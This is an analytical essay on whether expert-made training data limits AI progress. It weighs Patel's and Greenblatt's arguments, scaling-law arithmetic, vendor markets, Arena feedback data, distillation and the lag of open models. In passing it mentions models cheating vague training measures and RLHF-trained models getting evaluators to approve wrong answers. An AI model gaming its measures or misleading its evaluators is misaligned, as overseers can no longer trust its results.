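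Patel also thinks the skills taught to models are narrow. Vendors advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and draft market research, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build environments to teach models web browsing and Excel. He argued that this approach would have no future if labs were close to a model that learns as people do.

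Reinforcement learning needs a model to succeed at a task some of the time, but those first successes don't always have to come from experts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed no demonstrations because it could already solve some problems after pre-training. Easier versions of a task, or a stronger model's solutions, can also supply the first successes. Experts are essential only where none of these is available, so a profession doesn't always have to wait for its own experts. The job listings are evidence of what labs buy, but they don't show how much worse the labs' models would be without it.

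### How much more data models need than people

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is the top of the range his figures allow:

$$\frac{10 \text{ trillion}}{200 \text{ million}} = 50{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{200 \text{ trillion}}{200 \text{ million}} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

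The gap between how much training humans and AI need is smaller for driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the 16 years of life before that count as training, Patel estimates that the total is a thousand to ten thousand times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their cars.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for us. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so the genome can't hold a trained model. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found a good way of learning.

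Another objection is that people also learn by seeing and touching. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens and a model trains on 100 trillion, the gap is only a thousandfold. Patel answers that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are no less intelligent.

The objection about size is more technical. Larger models learn more from each example, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a frontier model has parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, describes a model's loss in terms of its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

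$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $E$ is the part of the loss that neither size nor data can remove. When a lab divides its computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. The lab could then use less data by a factor of

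$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain the gap. However, the calculation assumes the optimal division, whereas labs train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. In a later write-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel notes that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the optimal amount of data. For a model at that extreme, the same formula gives a saving of about 140 times. That is far short of 50,000, but it would close much of a thousandfold gap.

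Nobody has tested the law anywhere near infinite size, either. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher James Tillman doubts another estimate based on Chinchilla scaling, that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

People seem to learn from far fewer examples than models do, but nearly all of the trillions of tokens that models train on are web text that no lab paid anyone to write. The comparison shows that models need many examples to learn language from scratch, which doesn't mean that a model that already knows most of pharmacology needs hundreds of pharmacists. Patel replies that a pre-trained model needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas an educated person doesn't. This part of his argument does bear on experts, but he supports it with the vendors' job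 listings and revenue, not with a measurement. It also leaves out what models learn from their prompts. Forethought points out that models already learn much more efficiently this way than in training. For example, a hospital can put its prescribing rules in the prompt, and the model can follow them without having trained on them.

Patel thinks models can be useful despite learning slowly. A lab trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations, so it can afford to teach common tasks very inefficiently. He has doubts about jobs that regularly raise unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

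### Greenblatt's test

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. He thought undoing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. He has also estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on experts who make or label individual data points at about $100 million a year.

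At $116 an hour, $100 million buys about 860,000 hours of expert work, or 430 people working full time. A lab would therefore keep a substantial core of experts under this test. But OpenAI reportedly planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, so a $100 million limit could cut that spending by up to 90%. A year's progress would then take at most 16 months.

Greenblatt's estimate can be turned into the usual test for a bottleneck, the effect of adding a tenth more. Suppose that the speed of progress depends on expert spending raised to some fixed power $\varepsilon$. If a 90% cut slows progress by 25%, then

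$$0.1^{\varepsilon} = 0.75, \qquad \varepsilon \approx 0.125, \qquad 1.1^{0.125} \approx 1.012$$

Increasing expert data by 10% would therefore speed up progress by at most 1.2%. That effect is too small for expert data to be a bottleneck, but the extra data could still be good value, since it would cost OpenAI only about 1% of what it spends on research computing.

This formula assumes that other inputs can partly replace experts, which Patel denies. He compared expert data to oil, which makes up about 1.5% of the economy but whose disappearance would halt the rest. Greenblatt pointed out that Patel had just used spending as evidence himself, citing a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. If spending shows importance, computing power must matter more, because labs spend 10 or 20 times as much on it. Patel replied that labs spend more on computing because it is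 easier to scale up.

Neither argument settles the question, because spending alone doesn't show whether an input is a bottleneck. Both could be right, since the oil comparison is about losing all of an input and Greenblatt's estimate is about having much less of it.

Greenblatt expects expert data to have a small effect on AI progress, for several reasons. One reason is that he thinks spending on researchers and experiments is much higher than spending on experts and has contributed more. However, the amount spent on something doesn't show how much it contributes.

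He also thinks that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because labs learned what to build and now use AI to build it. Experts still supply what the AI lacks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a private equity specialist might design an environment for a cross-border buyout, with its documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. It suggests that AI agents could speed this up, for example by interviewing the specialist. If so, the same number of experts would yield more environments, but the specialist would still have to know how such a buyout works.

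Greenblatt thinks most labelling requires decent judgement more than knowledge the model lacks. Skywork's results fit this view, since annotators who were rarely specialists made large improvements with the help of search engines and language models. The hospital cases are the exception, and neither Greenblatt nor Patel has measured how common such exceptions are.

His last reason is transfer, meaning that training in one field improves a model in another. As far as he can tell, Anthropic hasn't hired large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep getting better in both fields. He would bet that randomly chosen training environments look very different from what customers ask models to do. He also estimates that a 2026 model can understand an unfamiliar codebase as well in an hour as a person does after a few weeks, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024,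 might have matched a person's understanding after a day. The newer model still falls short of someone who has worked on the code for two years.

Patel doubted that this extends to very different work. He said a bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how much time the graduate had been given to learn, and argued that a quick generalist with time to practise and talk to people would do quite well in most fields.

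In *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Patel as saying that a model learns a task only from examples of that task, and says this isn't true even of current models. Whether that view is right depends largely on what counts as the same task. Only pharmacists can provide examples of reviewing prescriptions, but if the skill is checking a document against a set of rules, a model might learn most of it from contracts and code and need a pharmacist only for the rules about drugs.

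### Better methods or more labour

Researchers who measure AI progress usually estimate how much of it comes from extra computing power and call the rest algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in 2025 that this name is misleading because much of the rest comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but far better results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says this may be true, but adds that a few techniques that work better at large scale may account for much of the measured gain.

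Better data can come from more labour or from better methods. To improve its pharmacy data, a lab could hire another 100 pharmacists or have an engineer write a filter that removes web pages with outdated drug advice. Millidge counts both as data progress, along with examples written by models, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that progress depends on experts. He argued from experience and suggested measuring the effect by training old and new model designs on old and new data.

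Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, later ran an experiment of this kind and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. For each of several years from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and gave them ten fairly easy tests.

| What changed | 2019 version | 2025 version | Gain in computing efficiency |
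|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 | 3.7 times |
| Training text | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0 times |

A model trained on the 2025 text needed about a twelfth as much computing power as one trained on the 2019 text to reach the same score. Better text helped old training recipes about as much as new ones.

The experiment's largest runs used only $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3's training. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to also learn from mediocre text. They also think that research on model design mattered mainly because it made large-scale training possible, which an experiment with small models can't show.

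Most of the collections were selected from the same crawl of the web, and newer ones did better because researchers had found better ways to choose pages. In the August debate, Greenblatt had classed such improvements as research that needs chips, not experts. The experiment supports Millidge's claim about pre-training, but Patel and Han didn't test expert-made data or any kind of post-training, where labs use most of the data they buy from vendors.

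### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics can show how far models can go beyond their human examples. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October 2026 its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, 63% fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the model produced most of the results from a single prompt to a single agent. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000.

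Nobody knew these solutions beforehand, so no expert could have demonstrated them, but experts may still have contributed a great deal to the training that made them possible. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and the proofs don't indicate how many mathematicians a lab paid. Labs have been buying mathematical data from vendors for years, as the waiting times for mathematics annotators show. Greenblatt, an outsider to Anthropic, has the impression that it hasn't hired many mathematicians, but these results came from OpenAI.

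The results show that models can go well beyond the people who wrote their examples when a program can check the work. This counts against a strict reading of Patel's argument, in which a model can do only what experts have shown it. But mathematics is unusually favourable because mathematicians have published their reasoning for centuries, so pre-training supplied an enormous body of expert work without developers having to pay experts by the hour. Hospital pharmacists, by contrast, have published very little about how they decide which prescription to look at first.

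AI progress has been uneven even within mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel agrees that AI does best on the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples to conjectures. But by Leech and colleagues' count, only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. AI seems limited less by the kind of proof a question requires than by its ability to think of good questions.

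Outside mathematics and programming, the evidence for transfer is harder to interpret. In a talk described in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, Shuchao Bi of Meta argues that models learn efficiently wherever a perfect simulator exists. He thinks this kind of learning is blocked in biology and experimental physics because simulation is impossible or too far from reality. Greenblatt replied to a similar worry that he could hardly name a field, even one where work is difficult to check, in which models had not improved greatly since GPT-4. He added that they could still be significantly worse than professionals at parts of a job.

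Greenblatt is probably right about the improvement, but a general rise in scores doesn't show how much of it came from transfer. Labs bought data from doctors, lawyers and bankers over the same years, so a model that got better at law might have learned from programming tasks or from the lawyers' data.

AI researchers also disagree. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion that Patel (2026) published in September, Millidge said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, said that progress still slows wherever a model has poor judgement or can't check its own work. In his view, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. The weakest skill limits the rate of progress, and it is likely to be one that no program can grade.

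### Patel's change of forecast

In November 2026, Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The main reason he gave was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics, where one model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar to mathematics because a lab can measure whether a new training method works and rarely needs deep new theory.

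Patel's forecast relies on a way around the data shortage that he had described in June. Labs would first automate AI research, and the automated researchers would then find ways for models to learn from fewer examples. He had doubted that this would happen soon, but no longer does. He still thinks current models learn poorly, and remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

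On data itself, he has moved towards Greenblatt's view. In the same discussion he says that data is a big part of AI progress, but that machine learning researchers seem able to make the improvements without being experts in anything else. He cites his experiment with Han and names filtering and synthetic data as the main sources of improvement. The experiment showed the value of filtering but, according to its write-up, didn't investigate methods of making synthetic data. The experiment also can't show whether post-training depends on experts.

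Cindy Wu, a critic, objected that Patel's forecast obscures the hardest part of training an automated researcher, which is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat, and that this takes data and environments. Patel answered that good measures already exist. A lab can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. These measures would reward a method that makes models learn better in general. They wouldn't show whether a particular model is ready to review prescriptions, so somebody would still have to measure that separately.

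His new forecast is also at the fast end of current forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On that timetable, labs could keep needing experts for well over a decade.

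### When data has to be better than human work

If models do overtake experts, the experts can no longer supply better examples, a problem Forethought considers in its September 2026 essay. So far, labs have brought their data closer to the best that people can produce by filtering out bad text, hiring specialists and building environments from software that skilled programmers wrote. Forethought calls the limit of this process the human-quality ceiling.

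To take a model beyond what human experts can teach it, a lab has to produce better training material itself. It could have a model think for a long time about a hard case, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. It could also set tasks that require better software than any that exists. Forethought thinks this will work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but expects it to cost more than learning from people.

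The essay compares this to a handicap that applies equally to every later step. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without the handicap. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower throughout but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems it considers more than doubled the length of this period of rapid self-improvement. It notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

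Today's models learned current AI methods from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about them. If an AI invented a new method, no such material would exist, and a few write-ups wouldn't be enough for a model that needs many examples. The AI would have to generate varied examples for each new method or learn from fewer examples.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the handicap stays the same. It is plausible where a program can check the result. But where people have to judge, checking gets harder as models improve. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF. The handicap could then grow with each step, and improvement might stop accelerating.

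Forethought also accepts that data might significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI first learns to do AI research as well as people do. Labs have plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning transfers poorly, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. This concern about coverage resembles Patel's original argument, applied to a single profession.

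After that stage, Forethought expects AI to learn as efficiently as people, but it would still need examples of ordinary work. If 1,000 people in each job recorded what they did for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience for each job. The data would still come from experts, but they would produce it by doing their normal jobs instead of writing rubrics. The main obstacle would be employers who refuse to share their data with a company that might sell the result to their competitors.

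### What would settle the disagreement

During the debate, Greenblatt proposed a direct experiment comparing two post-training processes. One would use the best current methods, text from the internet and a tiny amount of expert work. The other would use 2024 methods and a very large amount of expert work. He expects the first to do quite well. The result would not mean much unless both started from the same pre-trained model. In his proposal, Anthropic's Mythos 5 builds the processes, and it has learned from years of expert data, so a good result with few new experts could partly reflect the work of earlier ones.

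Other observations would also help:

| Observation | If each skill needs its own experts | If methods and transfer matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in a field where labs buy no expert data and no program can check the answers | Far behind similar fields where they do | Nearly as fast |
| Expert hours needed to bring a model up to standard in a new profession | Stay about the same as models improve | Fall with each generation |
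| Gains from adding more expert tasks to a fixed training process | Continue over thousands of tasks | Level off after a small core |

Total spending on experts is less informative than any of these, because labs whose revenue is growing fast would probably buy more expert data whether or not progress depended on it.

Patel and Han list the value of additional high-quality data as an open question. A lab could measure it by training copies of one model on 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 expert tasks from a new field, using the same computing power for each, and testing them on work that the tasks didn't cover. Outsiders can't easily do this with a frontier model, but they could test models on a profession whose data labs haven't bought. For example, if labs buy plenty of data from hospital pharmacists and none from veterinary ones, a test written by vets would show whether a model's improvement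 at treating people extends to dogs.

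## How capital and compute give some labs an advantage

Expert data could decide which lab is ahead even if AI progress as a whole doesn't depend on it. A lab that can afford to hire hundreds of pharmacists should have a better model for prescriptions than one that can't, at least until the poorer lab finds a cheaper way to get the same skill. Money also pays for computing power, staff and popular products, which can each produce better training data. Rivals can copy some of these advantages within months, but others are much harder to copy.

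### Buying from vendors

Lambert explains that vendors have limited supply, so they favour buyers with big budgets and well-known names. In an Interconnects post from around the release of Llama 3.1 in 2024, he compared getting access to a good vendor with getting Nvidia's latest chips, since both depended on whom the buyer knew. Vendors wanted prestigious customers and often gave discounts on the first batches. An unknown lab could try a newer vendor that was picking up the customers Scale AI had turned away.

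Access has probably become easier since then. Many more companies now sell expert data, and plenty of annotators are short of work. Mercor's customers include young labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子. A researcher at a newer lab told Barber and Denain about contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. However, one founder said that contracts for environments were often worth seven figures or more per quarter, which is at least $4 million a year.

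A large budget also makes failure affordable. Lambert thinks labs probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. Suppose that each $500,000 purchase has a 40% chance of improving the model. A lab that can afford only one has a 60% chance of getting nothing, which is what happened to Hugging Face with its preference data. If a lab makes ten purchases, the chance that all of them fail is

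$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

The richer lab also learns from its early failures, so its later purchases should go better.

Lambert thinks few teams have the time and skill to make full use of human data. Richer labs can hire more of the people who do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with less computing power can compete, estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier are more interested in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working. Two labs could therefore buy the same prescription tasks and get different results, because one has its model practise each task many times and the other only trains its model to imitate a few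 finished solutions.

### Exclusive tasks and private records

A lab can also pay to keep a task from its competitors. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. This is roughly what a seller would charge if it otherwise expected to sell the task to four or five labs.

Exclusivity raises the total cost of a task by a smaller proportion for labs that spend more on computing. Suppose an ordinary prescription task costs $1,000 and an exclusive one $4,500. If a lab also spends $2,400 per task on computing, which is Mechanize's estimate, exclusivity raises its total from $3,400 to $6,900, or about double. For a lab that spends only $480 on computing, the total rises from $1,480 to $4,980, more than triple.

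If a lab buys exclusive rights to tasks written by pharmacists, a competitor can still hire other pharmacists to write similar ones, perhaps through the same vendor. Exclusive rights therefore give the lab a lasting advantage only if nobody else can produce tasks as good.

That is more likely with a company's own software and records. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. They don't know the terms, but think such companies often help to create environments or tasks because they know their own products best. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. MBI Deep Dives mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, bid for Spirit Airlines' data in a bankruptcy auction. Rivals can't recreate an airline's records,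 although they can hire another pharmacist.

### Meta and Scale AI

A vendor learns a lot about its customers from their orders. If a lab orders 5,000 comparisons about drug interactions, the vendor knows that the lab is worried about that topic, and the instructions show what the lab wants its next model to do. Customers therefore have to trust the vendor not to share this information.

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google and OpenAI, two of Scale's most important customers, moved their work to other suppliers, although OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale. Scale could still promise to keep its customers' plans secret, but they would now be sharing those plans with a company partly owned by a competitor.

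Google and OpenAI could still get expert data after the deal, because Surge was already about as large as Scale, Mercor was growing fast, and annotators are contractors who can sign up with another vendor. Scale didn't meet all of Meta's needs either. Mercor's annotators were still tagging Instagram videos for Meta that November. Meta stopped working with Mercor only after an attack on Mercor's software supply chain in March 2026, and had not resumed by July, according to 茄子. Scale's loss of customers suggests that a lab can't easily corner the supply by buying a vendor, because much of the vendor's value depends on its neutrality.

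Labs can protect their plans more securely by hiring their own annotators and engineers, but only a lab with steady demand can keep such a team busy. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house, partly for secrecy.

### Who Mercor sells to

According to 茄子, Mercor gets about 91% of its revenue from foundation-model companies and depends heavily on its main customers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Losing one of them would hurt Mercor badly, so it has a strong reason to put their projects first when annotators are scarce.

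However, Mercor wants more customers, which should spread expert data more widely. It told investors that AI start-ups and large ordinary companies would bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028, and that foundation-model companies would account for less than a third of revenue by 2030. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor already builds private benchmarks for companies and then trains models to do better on them. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, a Mercor investor, expects more such customers as open models become good enough to build on. Both Mercor and Das stand to profit if investors believe their forecasts.

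Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it succeeds, the experts who now write tasks for American labs could write similar ones for their Chinese competitors. A vendor earns more by selling to every lab than by protecting one lab's lead, unless that lab pays enough for exclusivity.

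### Turning computing power into data

Labs with spare computing power can produce some tasks without a vendor. Suppose a model writes prescription tasks, only 5% of them are usable, and it takes $50 of computing to find out whether each one is. Leaving aside the cost of writing them, each usable task costs

$$\frac{\$50}{0.05} = \$1{,}000$$

This price is in the middle of the range that vendors charge, though a lab that owns its chips might pay half as much. The lab can also retest the tasks with each new model, dropping those that have become too easy and bringing back some that were once too hard.

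Some labs have much more computing power than others. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Labs use most of their computing for experiments, including tests of whether a new dataset improves a model. A lab with ten times the computing power of a competitor can test ten mixtures of training data at once, while the competitor has to test them one after another or guess which is best.

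This advantage takes the form of better data, but it comes from computing power. A smaller lab with the same pharmacists and contracts would still end up with fewer tested tasks.

### Feedback from users

A lab with a popular product can collect comparisons from its users without hiring annotators. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which they prefer. If a product had 50 million daily users and one in a thousand gave one comparison each day, the lab would collect 50,000 a day, and in about four weeks would match the 1.4 million that Meta collected for Llama 2. It would also keep getting new comparisons as its model changed.

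Patients can't reliably tell whether an answer about warfarin is right, so feedback from users has the same weaknesses as generalists' judgements, and labs have less control over who gives it. It is more informative when users are professionals doing their own work. A programmer who keeps, rewrites or throws away a model's code gives a skilled judgement for free. Barber and Denain say that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use such data to build training tasks.

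In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert calls training on feedback from real use the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, give these labs a constant supply of real problems, and the labs might train directly on the results. Developers of open models get less of this feedback because users can run the models privately. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without the developer learning which prescriptions the model got wrong.

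Labs also receive feedback from visitors to Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million comparisons and found that some companies got far more of this data than others. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%.

Several practices contributed to the difference in how much Arena data companies got. Arena showed some companies' models much more often. A model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Companies could also test unreleased versions, and Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. A company that serves its own model also sees every prompt visitors send, while one that relies on another host may have to ask Arena for a fifth of the data.

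To see how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
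| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data made the model much better at Arena-style questions but no better at MMLU. Some of the gain may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena's operators disputed their account. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that big labs simply develop more models. It also points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. LMArena puts open models' share of the data at 40.9%, and Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to a similar 38.6%.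 The two sides disagree mostly about whether that split is fair.

Arena now also sells comparisons, so labs with bigger budgets can buy more of them. Lambert notes that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of offering companies a paid testing service.

### What smaller developers can use

Vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data they buy, so researchers without large budgets often can't use it. Hugging Face was able to publish its No Robots dataset, so buyers can sometimes get different terms. But few human preference datasets are public, and even fewer come with full documentation of how annotators produced them.

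Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best exception. The 2025 release, HelpSteer3-Preference, covers general questions, science, programming and languages other than English, and NVIDIA describes how it chose annotators and which judgements it discarded. The dataset has about 1/35 as many comparisons as Meta collected for Llama 2 two years earlier. NVIDIA sells chips to most companies that train models, so unlike a lab, it gains when more people can train them.

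Developers who release their models openly usually keep much of their data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that even NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a leading example of openness, come with only part of their training data.

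Smaller developers can also use AI feedback, which was enough for Tülu 3 to compete with Meta's model. *Breaking the Resource Monopoly* (Huang, 2026) describes research on post-training without human labels, in which models produce their own reasoning examples. But to teach a model something it doesn't already know, a small developer usually needs help from a stronger model.

### Copying what a rival paid for

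Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a lab benefit from expert data it never bought. Suppose lab A pays pharmacists $1.5 million for 1,000 prescription tasks and spends $2.4 million on computing to train its model on them. Lab B then sends A's model 20,000 prescription questions and gets a 5,000-token answer to each. At $15 per million tokens, the price used in Mechanize's estimate, the answers cost $1,500. B can fine-tune its own model on these answers and acquire much of the skill that A spent $3.9 million to teach.

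B has no access to the tasks or the graders, so it can't easily use reinforcement learning to improve on A's answers. It also copies A's mistakes and learns only about the questions it thought to ask. When A's next model comes out, B has to start again.

Distillation is cheap compared with buying expert data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At $15 per million tokens, the first amount would cost $60,000 and the second $1.5 million. By comparison, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in a year.

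Distillation copies some skills better than others, and how well it works also depends on the size of the new model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models and tested them on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
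| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's mathematical ability but lost almost a third of its science score. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's small models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. If this pattern is general, a small copy might learn how to work through a prescription but lose some of the rarer drug interactions.

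### What labs did about distillation in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It said they had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so volume alone wouldn't identify such an account.

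Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. It calls distillation itself a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Chinese organisations have continued to use American models' outputs. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that the organisations were doing so in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restrictions on buying chips.

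According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that this would slow their progress. This suggests that ByteDance thought distillation would help, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the ban slowed it down.

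A lab can best protect itself by not releasing its strongest model, or by offering it only to selected customers. Both options reduce revenue, so the lab has to decide whether a longer lead is worth the lost sales.

### How far behind the followers are

If purchased data gave a lasting advantage, the gap between rich labs and the rest should grow. Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models instead, the latter being models whose parameters anyone can download. This comparison is imperfect because some rich companies also release open-weight models, but most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese labs with much less computing power.

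*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so money alone evidently doesn't determine which labs keep up.

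Using its own index of model capabilities, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, at release (Raschka) | January 2025 | 130 days |
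| Average on Epoch's index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Average on Epoch's index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Questions about assembling furniture (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |

The overall lag has stayed at a few months for almost two years, but these figures probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Labs may reach a score with a private model well before they release anything, and the first closed model to match an open one may have scored a good deal higher. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

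Open models also trail closed ones by less on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Lambert likewise thinks that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores, and that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. A hospital's prescriptions resemble a private benchmark more than a public one, so the lag that matters to the hospital may be closer to nine months than to three.

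### Whether the lead comes from data or computing power

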